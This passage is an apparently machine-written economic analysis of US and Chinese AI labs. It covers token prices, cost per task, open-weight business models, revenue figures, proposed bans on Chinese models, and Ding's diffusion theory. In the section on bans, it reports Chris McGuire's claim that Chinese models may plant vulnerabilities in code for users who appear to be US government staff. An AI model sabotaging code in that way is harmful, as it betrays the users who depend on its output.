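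Customers' behaviour supports the claim for some uses and not for others. On OpenRouter, a frontier model typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks as buyers move to newer ones. Zhang and colleagues found that its share of tokens halves in nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, but doesn't shrink for translation. Translators seem to have models that are good enough, while programmers still gain from switching. OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most, so a large company with a tested system would probably move more slowly in every category.

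Older chips can also stay in use. An Nvidia H100 moves 3.35 terabytes a second from memory and the newer B200 moves 8, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. When memory bandwidth is the limit, the H100 generates tokens at about 42 percent of the B200's speed. An owner who has already paid for an H100 can run it at a profit as long as customers pay more than the cost of power and upkeep.

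The H100 suits small models best. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, which take up about 142 gigabytes at four bits each, so a handful of H100s can run it. K3's weights alone would fill 20. Newer chips also have a growing advantage in running agents, which depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. American companies have more of both the older and the newer chips, so they benefit in both cases.

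### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

In spring 2026, CAISI compared the full cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of an American model, to account for differences in how many tokens models use. It excluded American models that performed much worse on public tests or cost much more per token. That left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, whose overall capability was close to DeepSeek's.

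DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. It left out two of its nine benchmarks, one because of its scoring method and the other because of technical problems.

The prices CAISI used, per million tokens, show why the result varied so much.

| | Cached input | Uncached input | Output |
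|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.0145 | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.075 | $0.75 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charged less for cached input and for output but more than twice as much for new input. Consider an agent's task with 900,000 cached input tokens, 100,000 uncached ones and 50,000 tokens of output. On DeepSeek it costs

0.9 × $0.0145 + 0.1 × $1.74 + 0.05 × $3.48 = $0.36

and on GPT-5.4 mini

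0.9 × $0.075 + 0.1 × $0.75 + 0.05 × $4.50 = $0.37

Other mixes of tokens produce a clear winner.

| Job | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task above | 900,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | $0.36 | $0.37 |
| Long agent job with more caching | 980,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | $0.22 | $0.31 |
| Reading a million new tokens | 0 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | $1.91 | $0.98 |
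| Short question, very long answer | 0 | 10,000 | 200,000 | $0.71 | $0.91 |

In general, DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini when the number of uncached input tokens was less than the sum of about 6 percent of the cached input tokens and 103 percent of the output tokens. DeepSeek was therefore cheaper for a programmer whose agent kept returning to the same code, and GPT-5.4 mini was cheaper for a law firm searching new documents.

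These calculations assume that both models use the same number of tokens. If DeepSeek had generated 100,000 tokens in the first task and GPT-5.4 mini had generated 50,000, DeepSeek would have cost $0.54, 46 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini.

Differences of that size do occur. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) tested models on 307 tasks that involve exploring a place and acting on what is there. Per task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 2.4 times as many input tokens and 34 times as many output tokens as OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna. Without caching, the average task would cost the same on both models if OpenAI charged two and a half times DeepSeek's off-peak price per token. Chinese models don't always use more tokens, though. Google's Gemini 4 Argon used more input tokens than either Kimi K3 or DeepSeek.

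Failures also add to the cost. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) divided the cost of running its long computer tasks by the number each model solved. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 cost $19 per solved task and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $838. But the totals, $285 and $30,581, imply that Hunyuan solved about 15 tasks and Astra about 36, so the additional ones cost roughly $1,400 each. Hunyuan can't do those tasks for buyers at any price. It makes sense to try the cheap model first if someone can tell quickly when it has failed. Checking is also expensive, since ten minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour costs as much as 27 attempts at $0.36 each.

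### Does China lead in low-cost inference?

The price gap depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison. The tokens *CFAgentBench* used for a full run would have cost between $0.78 and $2.98 on open-weight models. At Anthropic's list prices, without caching discounts, the same number would have cost about $12 on its cheapest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and $57 on Claude Opus 4.8. Chan's "fraction of the cost" describes that comparison well, but not CAISI's, in which a small American model nearly matched DeepSeek.

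Chinese prices have changed several times since CAISI's test. In late May, DeepSeek cut V4 Pro's price by 75 percent, which lowered the cost of the $0.36 task to $0.09. It then raised prices and began charging double at peak times. At the rates in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* in early September, the task cost $0.18 off-peak and $0.37 at peak. The peak cost was the same as on GPT-5.4 mini.

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September and said it outperformed V4 Pro in tests and finished jobs sooner, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). At the off-peak prices that Yotta Labs (2026) lists, the same task would cost about 5 cents. DeepSeek cancelled its plan to send all V4 Pro requests to the new model, so some customers presumably still wanted the old one.

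Other Chinese companies joined the price war. Xiaomi cut some prices by as much as 99 percent in May, and Tencent's cloud business cut its prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5 percent in June. Analysts quoted in *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) said companies were using discounts to win market share.

Yet the average price of Chinese models nearly doubled in 2026, to €1.80 per million tokens, according to figures from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, cited in *Chinas KI-Modelle kosten 2026 fast doppelt so viel wie im Vorjahr* (Dobler, 2026). The two trends can coexist if companies discount their older and smaller models while launching bigger ones at higher prices.

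Evidence suggests that DeepSeek sells at a profit, although low prices raise the suspicion that Chinese companies sell at a loss. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company aims to earn back the cost of its equipment within ten months, Zhou reports. If the equipment lasts 60 months, revenue would be six times the equipment's cost, a gross margin of about 83 percent. The Information reported an actual margin of 82.9 percent for January to July. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes an insider who said in June that DeepSeek's price was approaching the cost of the electricity, but this evidence is weaker because the insider is unnamed.

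Gross margin leaves out research and salaries, so DeepSeek may still lose money overall. But it doesn't appear to lose money on each token, and outside hosts can undercut its prices. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists that model at $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, compared with DeepSeek's off-peak prices of $0.22 and $0.66 in early September. DeepSeek's low prices probably come more from efficient design than from subsidy. V4.1 Flash, for example, needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as its predecessor to store the text it has processed.

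Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to serve it, according to Yotta Labs. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it across four linked servers. Zhou cites a test on a single server with eight B300s, and based on that test, the cost of renting the server works out to about $17.70 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens. Moonshot charges $12 for the same amount on the further-trained K3.1 Pro.

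The test doesn't prove that Moonshot sells below cost. Moonshot can use far more chips together, serve larger batches and pay less for chips than the retail rental price, and most real jobs contain much more input than output. But the test does support Chris McGuire's view that K3 isn't a particularly cheap model to run.

Moonshot also couldn't serve everyone who wanted K3. Duncan reports in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that within days of the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could serve existing ones, which meant new customers couldn't benefit from the low price. DeepSeek's double rates are another sign of scarce capacity, since they apply during working hours, on weekdays from 9 to 12 and from 14 to 18 Beijing time.

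American companies face shortages as well. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold, though its evidence on demand was indirect. If demand keeps growing faster than capacity, buyers will bid up the price of the best models, and the suppliers with the most chips will be able to sell the most. China has an advantage in designing models that need little hardware per token, but no similar advantage in supplying tokens in bulk.

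### Chinese models on American machines

Customers can buy access to a Chinese model from an American company, which can run it on its own chips once the weights are public. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia chips in the cloud, and Nvidia offers K3 through a trial service. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to SemiAnalysis, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. The Fireworks total covers every model it hosts, not only Chinese ones.

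Most of the money then goes to whoever owns the machines. When a customer buys K3 from Moonshot, Moonshot keeps what is left after paying for computing, and if it rents Nvidia chips abroad, some of the price goes to the chips' owner. When an American host sells K3, the host keeps the margin. Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement only from large hosts, so Moonshot can earn something from them but has no claim on small hosts' revenue.

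A company of any size that runs K3 only for its own staff owes Moonshot nothing. It still pays for chips, power and engineers, and if the chips are Nvidia's, an American company has profited from selling them before the model is used.

Chinese developers thus give away much of the income from their cheapest models, and American businesses can use those models without depending on Chinese data centres. McGuire's proposed ban on American clouds hosting Chinese models would end that arrangement. The security case for the ban, given in Froman's interview with him, is that Chinese models may put flaws into the code they write and that nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights. Under the ban, American customers would lose some of their cheapest options, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have less reason to keep cutting the prices of their small models.

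## Closed products and open weights

Moonshot sells Kimi much as Anthropic sells Claude, by monthly subscription or by the million tokens. But Moonshot also publishes Kimi's weights, so customers can buy the same model from other companies. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, which lets it control who sells the model. The American lead will pay for itself only if that control is worth a lot of money.

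### Two ways to get paid

People reach a closed model through its developer's apps, through tools built around it, or through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. Claude Code is a tool built around Claude that lets it read a programmer's files, run commands and correct its own mistakes. Engineers call such software a harness. SemiAnalysis credits Anthropic with being the first to get the model and the harness right together. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, OpenAI's coding tool was cruder, and OpenAI was also busy with projects such as a web browser.

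Owning the tool may also help a lab train its next model. When people work in Claude Code, Anthropic can potentially use their feedback for reinforcement learning. Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that this is the first clear technical area in which closed labs can dominate open ones. A lab learns much less from a model that runs on other companies' machines.

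Z.ai and Moonshot publish their models' weights but now earn most of their revenue as closed developers do, by selling access through an API. Installing models on clients' own machines brought in 73.7 percent of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, but in the first half of 2026, 86.5 percent came from its API and related services, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). At Moonshot, API sales made up more than 70 percent of revenue in June, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*.

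Moonshot has also started asking for a share of what other hosts earn. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2", as Willison recounts. The K3 licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement.

In August 2026, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, seeking up to 30 percent of their revenue from hosting K3, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* (2026). A host that gave up 30 percent would have to charge 43 percent more to keep the same income per token (1 / 0.7 = 1.43), which would make K3 less of a bargain.

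### Why companies open or close their models

Publishing good models lets Chinese labs win users they lack the chips to serve. It also helps the labs look close to the frontier, which Lambert considers crucial to their fundraising.

Outside developers then improve the models at no cost to the lab. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official releases with versions that outsiders had fine-tuned (trained further for particular tasks). In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, though their advantage was smaller for larger models.

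The Chinese government wants open models as well. Jin and colleagues found in its policy documents that it expects open models to attract developers, help set technical standards and reduce dependence on foreign technology. They also think American export controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models. Around major US policy announcements, developers made an average of 0.143 more copies a week of each language-model code repository associated with China, and 0.012 more of each one associated with the United States. The increase was much larger for the Chinese repositories but still small, at about one extra copy of each every seven weeks. Chinese developers may also have had other reasons to copy more code at those times.

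Companies have more reason to withhold a model's weights once customers will pay well for the model. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight Qwen 2.5 models in 2024 but withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max two years later. Safety is another reason to withhold them, because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards fairly easily. Chris McGuire told Froman that this could become a significant risk once open models can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos.

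More American companies are publishing weights. Besides Amazon's Ergo, open-weight models include Nvidia's Nemotron family and Gemma 4, which Google offers alongside the closed Gemini. Amazon and Nvidia have a commercial reason to give models away, since they sell the computing power needed to run them. Lambert expects the United States to slowly regain ground in the use of open models from early 2027.

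A company's nationality is therefore a less reliable guide than it used to be to whether the company will publish its weights. Its other businesses don't determine this either. Alibaba sells cloud computing, as Amazon does, but still closed its best model. Moonshot depends on its models for revenue, as Anthropic does, but still publishes their weights.

### Users, payers and revenue

American chatbots have large audiences. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. In October, according to PPC Land, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Gemini's figure is easier to reach because it includes people who open the app only once a month. Neither figure separates paying users from free users.

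Moonshot's Kimi lost users before its revenue took off. Its monthly users fell from a peak of more than 20 million to roughly 9 million by the end of 2025, partly because of DeepSeek's rise, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. After Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, it told investors that the number of paying users had quadrupled within days and that overseas revenue had passed domestic revenue, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*.

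Companies usually quote annualized revenue, roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, rather than booked revenue, which they record in their accounts for a period that has ended. Curry (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* that Moonshot's annualized revenue rose from $200 million in April to $300 million by July. According to 杨 (2026) in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*, it passed $1 billion in August, after the launch of K3, and the company is aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year.

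Annualized revenue and booked revenue can differ greatly. Z.ai told investors that its annualized revenue reached $1.6 billion in August, but it had booked only 954 million yuan in the first half of the year, which The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half* converts to $142 million.

Fast growth explains most of the difference. 华尔街见闻's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026) reports that Z.ai's annualized revenue grew fifteenfold between January and July, to $1 billion, so it started at about $67 million. When revenue grows at a steady rate from a to b, its average over the period is

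(b − a) / ln(b / a)

For Z.ai that is about $345 million a year, or $172 million in six months. The company booked a little less, which is reasonable because its half-year ended before the July figure. So the $1.6 billion is believable as an annual rate for August, but Z.ai would have to keep those customers for a year to earn it.

Z.ai now aims for $3 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, according to *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* (Li, 2026). If annualized revenue grows steadily from $1 billion in July to that target, Z.ai will book about $900 million in the second half and just over $1 billion for the whole year.

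| Company | Publishes its flagship's weights | Annualized revenue | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | More than $65 billion | August |
| OpenAI | No | About $50 billion | End of November |
| Z.ai | Usually | $1.6 billion | August |
| Moonshot | Usually | More than $1 billion | August |
| MiniMax | Usually | More than $800 million | August |

Anthropic's figure comes from SemiAnalysis and OpenAI's from The Wall Street Journal, via Fortune. They aren't enough to tell which company is bigger, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full. Axios reported a September figure for OpenAI, calculated the same way, of $70 billion.

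The gap between countries is much too large for accounting to explain. In August, Anthropic alone was earning about 19 times as much as Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax together. That comparison leaves out ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, three of China's most important developers. ByteDance's income from its Doubao chatbot and Alibaba's from Qwen are hard to isolate because both companies have much larger businesses in advertising and shopping. But 华尔街见闻 reported that ByteDance's video generator, Seedance 2.0, was bringing in nearly 1 billion yuan a month by July, which is about $1.8 billion a year. Even if ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek together earned ten times as much from AI as Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, the Chinese total would be little more than half of Anthropic's.

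Chinese AI companies' revenue is growing very fast from this low base. Z.ai's annualized revenue grew from $100 million to $1 billion in five months, while Anthropic's took 15. But Anthropic had the harder job because it had to persuade programmers to pay for coding agents, whereas Z.ai entered the market when they were already buying them.

### What downloads and token counts miss

Revenue doesn't capture companies' private use of open-weight models, so researchers also use other measures, such as downloads from Hugging Face. Lambert calls download counts very noisy. An automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a cloud company may download it once and serve a million people. He still finds that almost every other measure of adoption correlates strongly with downloads, especially in comparisons between China and the United States.

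Derivative models are a better sign of serious interest, because fine-tuning a model takes work. But many are experiments that nobody else uses. Counting them also favours small models, since few people can afford to fine-tune one with trillions of parameters.

Papers and patents give conflicting impressions of how much Americans use Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies use them too. But American patents almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, while they often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance departments discourage mentioning Chinese models. If so, patents understate the models' commercial use. Delay may also explain some of the absence, because patent applications normally stay secret for 18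 months and Chinese models became popular later than ChatGPT did.

Token counts from OpenRouter, where Xiaomi's MiMo models rose quickly, reflect commercial use more closely. Kimi K2.5 ranked third there early in 2026, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. But OpenRouter's counts exclude ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, as well as tokens that large companies buy directly from model developers.

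A large share of tokens may also bring in little money. For example, if Fireworks charged 20 cents per million tokens, the 40 trillion tokens it was processing each day in August would bring in about $2.9 billion a year, less than a twentieth of Anthropic's revenue.

All these measures can change faster than actual use. Lambert says companies often set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough. An old Llama or Qwen model may keep sorting a company's documents for years without adding a download or appearing on OpenRouter.

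### Does the best model pay for the next one?

One reason to expect a lasting American lead is that it may fund itself. Customers pay a premium for the best model, and its developer spends that revenue on the chips and research that produce the next leading model. A follower earns less from each generation and falls further behind.

The first step has worked very well so far. Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since it made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. SemiAnalysis argues that DeepSeek's R1, which caused a panic in January 2025, did almost no economically valuable work. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, by contrast, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

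Matching Claude's test scores may not be enough to win over Anthropic's customers. SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3, which scores higher on benchmarks. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's products, such as Claude Code and Claude Tag, but more to benchmarks being an imperfect proxy for real work.

Rivals can copy a good harness, and anyone can build one around open weights, so Anthropic's advantage in products may not last. If Fable itself is better at work the tests don't cover, that advantage will be harder to match. The staff of one technical research firm are also unusual customers. Their work is difficult and their time is expensive, so a small improvement is worth more to them than to a company that sorts customer emails.

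Revenue covers only part of the cost of a new model, and investors cover the rest. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web, so customers covered less than half of what it spent. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its November share sale, more than a year's revenue at the August rate. Revenue also attracts this investment. As Interconnects puts it, "Only real AI revenue begets more investment".

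Investors have valued followers highly too. In September, Z.ai announced plans to raise about $5 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). That was 35 times its revenue for the first half of the year. Moonshot was raising money at a $50 billion valuation, while Z.ai had a market value of $66 billion and DeepSeek was valued at around $74 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot's valuation was about 50 times its annualized revenue, compared with at most 27 times for Anthropic, which was valued at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.

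In May, Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight labs would be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, and that their models would suffer three to nine months later. The autumn's fundraising is evidence against his timing. But Z.ai's shares fell 75 percent, from HK$2,980 in late June to HK$740 by 17 September, so investors' enthusiasm may not be dependable. Z.ai also lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of the year, more than twice its revenue.

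A shortage of chips limits how much followers can earn, even when customers want their models. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after K3's launch, and Li reports that a lack of compute held back Z.ai's growth until it raised more money. Z.ai had nearly 7 million registered API users in August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026), and it was adding more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips. American labs also run short of compute, but they have far more chips, so they can turn much more of their demand into revenue. This is the best reason to think revenue will keep the leaders ahead.

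### Can cheap models take the money away?

Others worry that if an open model does nearly the same work for less, customers will switch or demand a discount, and the American labs will lose the profits that justify the next model. McGuire warns that American companies won't be able to justify spending billions on models that Chinese companies can copy for free through distillation. SemiAnalysis describes a broader fear that models could become a commodity, which would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins".

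A modest price cut can sharply reduce the money a lab has left after producing its tokens. Suppose a lab sells $100 worth of tokens that cost $40 to produce, which leaves $60 for research and everything else. If competition forces its price down by 20 percent, the same tokens bring in $80 and leave $40, a third less. The lab would have to sell 50 percent more tokens to make up the loss.

American labs have already made some concessions, as their price changes at the end of August showed. OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly flat in October and November, though Anthropic and Google may have taken more of its business than Chinese companies did. Judging by the total revenue of American labs, customers don't appear to be leaving them for free models.

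The Chinese companies want profits too. Z.ai raised its API prices by about 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still grew by about 400 percent, 华尔街见闻 reports. If every customer paid the higher prices, Z.ai's API revenue rose roughly ninefold. Its subscriptions abroad cost almost as much as Claude Code. A follower that charges nearly as much as the leader threatens the leader's margins less than one that gives its work away. Moonshot is also moving toward charging for its work, by trying to collect 30 percent from cloud companies.

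Other hosts can undercut Z.ai's prices by serving the same open models, so Z.ai can charge more only while customers value something the hosts lack, such as a convenient coding plan. An American lab with a closed model faces no such competition until somebody releases an open model that is just as good.

At the current gap in general ability, that takes roughly three to five months. If, for illustration, Anthropic kept half its revenue after paying to run its models, then at $65 billion a year it would have nearly $11 billion left after four months. A short head start could therefore bring in many times the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading system. It is less clear that this money would also cover failed experiments, salaries and years of data-centre contracts.

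Lost margins therefore threaten a lab's expansion more than its next training run. Investors are paying for growth far beyond today's revenue. If they decided that every advance would become a cheap commodity within months, they might stop funding the extra chips long before customers stopped paying for Claude.

### Proposals to bar Chinese models

Washington could protect those margins by keeping Chinese models out of American business, as McGuire proposes. His ban would cover both open and closed models, though people wouldn't be jailed for downloading Kimi at home. He wants the Commerce Department to impose most of the ban through its rules on information and communications technology, which let it block dealings in foreign products on security grounds. Export controls would cover the use of American chips. The government has already barred Chinese cars and routers for security reasons.

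McGuire's reasons concern security rather than profits. He says there is evidence that Chinese models are more likely to put vulnerabilities into code when the users appear to be US government employees.

In July 2026, around the time of K3's release, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that a clampdown would push innovation offshore and hand the field to China. Anthropic didn't sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

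McGuire's proposal only partly conflicts with the letter. He would leave American open-weight models alone, and he says nobody in Washington is pushing to ban open weights as such. But several signatories would lose business under his plan. Nvidia sells chips to people who run Chinese models, and a month after the letter Microsoft and Google were discussing hosting K3. OpenAI's position is less obvious, because a ban on Chinese models would remove some of its cheapest competitors.

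David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, instead took K3 as evidence that the United States was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of new models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks objects that American companies would wait for approval while Chinese ones didn't, and American regulators can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights. McGuire's plan would address part of this objection, since the government could still keep American businesses from using the lab's model.

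Lambert considers bans on open models impossible to implement. Training a strong model costs little compared with running one for millions of people, so if one country forbids publication, someone elsewhere will eventually publish one. That is a convincing objection to banning open weights in general, but McGuire's ban would mainly affect businesses. Large cloud companies publish lists of the models they host, and they would probably comply.

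Enforcement would be much harder inside companies that run models privately. If American businesses already leave Chinese models out of their patents, as Jin and colleagues suspect, they may not volunteer the information to a regulator. The ban would also not affect sales in other countries, where American labs would still have to compete with Kimi on price. And officials would have to decide whether a model still counts as Chinese if an American company fine-tuned it from Qwen and sells it under its own name.

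## Whether wide use counts for more than the best model

American companies that run Qwen or Kimi benefit from technology developed in China. Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the countries that use a major technology most widely usually gain the most from it, whoever invented it. If that holds for AI, a few months' lead in models matters less than how many offices, hospitals and factories use them.

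### Ding's theory

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, which have uses in nearly every industry. He said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users". Electricity's potential users included almost the whole economy. But the benefits took decades to arrive, because a factory gained little from electricity until its owners had bought motors, rearranged the production line and trained people to run it.

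Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) compares three industrial revolutions. Meacci (2025), reviewing it in *International Affairs*, says it challenges the view that economic dominance goes to the country where the innovations happen. In the first revolution, Britain gained by spreading machinery through many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and of engineers who could use them.

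The third case is the closest to today's argument. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan didn't, and Ding argues that this was because American businesses put computers to wider use.

Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" if it is good at inventing but poor at spreading what it invents. Such a country is less likely to keep rising than its inventions suggest, according to a passage quoted by ChinaTalk. He thought China had this problem. In his congressional testimony, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) called China "far from being a science and technology superpower" when judged by its ability to spread technology. His evidence in *China's AI Implementation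 Gap* included limited adoption of earlier information technology, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. He told senators that Chinese companies lagged far behind in adopting cloud computing and industrial software, Delaney reported in the South China Morning Post.

Many people now use Ding's premise to reach the opposite conclusion. R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that diffusion is "where the power actually lies", and that China was wiring its factory floors while Americans looked at benchmarks. Edelman and Ding agree that diffusion is what matters but disagree about which country is better at it. Ding's evidence is more than three years old.

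### Why AI might be different

Ding draws on only three industrial revolutions, and he is careful about what they prove. He told a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was asking how technology would have helped Britain become a great power if it was the driving force, not offering an overall explanation of Britain's rise.

The best objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, couldn't improve themselves. An AI model that does research might help design its successor, so its owner could pull far ahead before other countries had finished installing the previous version. AI might also speed up the slow part of adoption by rewriting a company's old software or teaching its staff. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding described AI as a "diffusion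 marathon" lasting decades. If AI can compress those decades into a few years, a six-month lead would matter much more.

The objection is still mostly a prediction. Anthropic's research seems to have sped up a great deal, but Chinese labs have roughly kept pace, so the leader has not yet pulled away. Until that changes, there is no strong reason to exempt AI from Ding's rule.

The rule is easiest to see with a simple calculation. A country's total gain from AI is roughly

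share of work that uses AI × average gain on that work

Suppose, for illustration, that American models save 20 percent of the cost of a job and Americans use them for 20 percent of their work, while Chinese models save 15 percent and people in China use them for 40 percent. The United States then saves 4 percent of the total cost of its work, and China saves 6 percent. A country whose models save three-quarters as much per job needs to use them for only a third more of its work to match the leader's overall savings. This doesn't apply to jobs the weaker model can't do at all, because using it more widely there saves nothing.

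### What the adoption surveys show

CSIS compared three surveys and found that they contradict one another. A survey by the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes put China ahead, McKinsey's showed a tie, and Microsoft's put the United States ahead.

| Survey | Date | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes | July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
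| SAS and Coleman Parkes | July 2024 | Organisations that had fully implemented it | 24% | 19% |
| McKinsey | March 2025 | Respondents using AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |

China's lead in the SAS survey comes entirely from organisations that were still testing generative AI. NBC Connecticut reported that 64 percent of the Chinese organisations were running initial tests, against 41 percent of the American ones. The rest of the 83 and 65 percent in the table had fully implemented the technology, which amounts to 19 percent of organisations in China and 24 percent in the United States. The respondents were also people responsible for generative AI or data analytics, whose organisations are more likely than most to be trying it.

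Microsoft's figures are better for comparing populations. They show that Americans are 1.7 times as likely as people in China to use AI, but China has more working-age users, about 150 million to America's 58 million, because its population is much larger. The share of people who use AI matters more for productivity, while the number of users matters more to a company that wants customers or feedback.

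Surveys within one country can disagree even more than these do. Census Bureau figures in Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* show that 17 to 20 percent of American businesses were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026. By December 2026, Fortune put the figure at a quarter. But NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026.

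Firm size probably explains much of the difference between surveys. Larger firms use AI more, and most businesses are small, so a survey that counts every business equally will report less use than one that gives big employers more weight. The wording of the questions also affects the results. Comparing an American figure from one survey with a Chinese figure from another would therefore be nearly worthless.

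A firm can also count as a user without using AI much. In the four-country survey, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that top executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that a quarter didn't use it at all. Firms reported little effect on employment or productivity. In China, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026), almost half of companies in a survey of 205 executives said their returns had fallen short of expectations, and many couldn't calculate the returns clearly. That sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that China has already turned wide use into large gains.

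Adoption figures don't show whose models people are using, either. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported jointly with another committee that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to track. On Ding's theory this helps the United States, since the benefit goes to the user, but the committee chairmen worry about dependence. They compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it without its developer's help. Still, replacing a model built deep into other software could be expensive.

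### Robots and "AI+"

China's government has made wide use of AI an explicit goal. Its "AI+" initiative covers fields as different as drug discovery and education, Chan told Congress. Official documents also use the term "general AI". USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress, explains that the term means AI with broad abilities that serves goals such as raising factory productivity, rather than the artificial general intelligence that American labs pursue.

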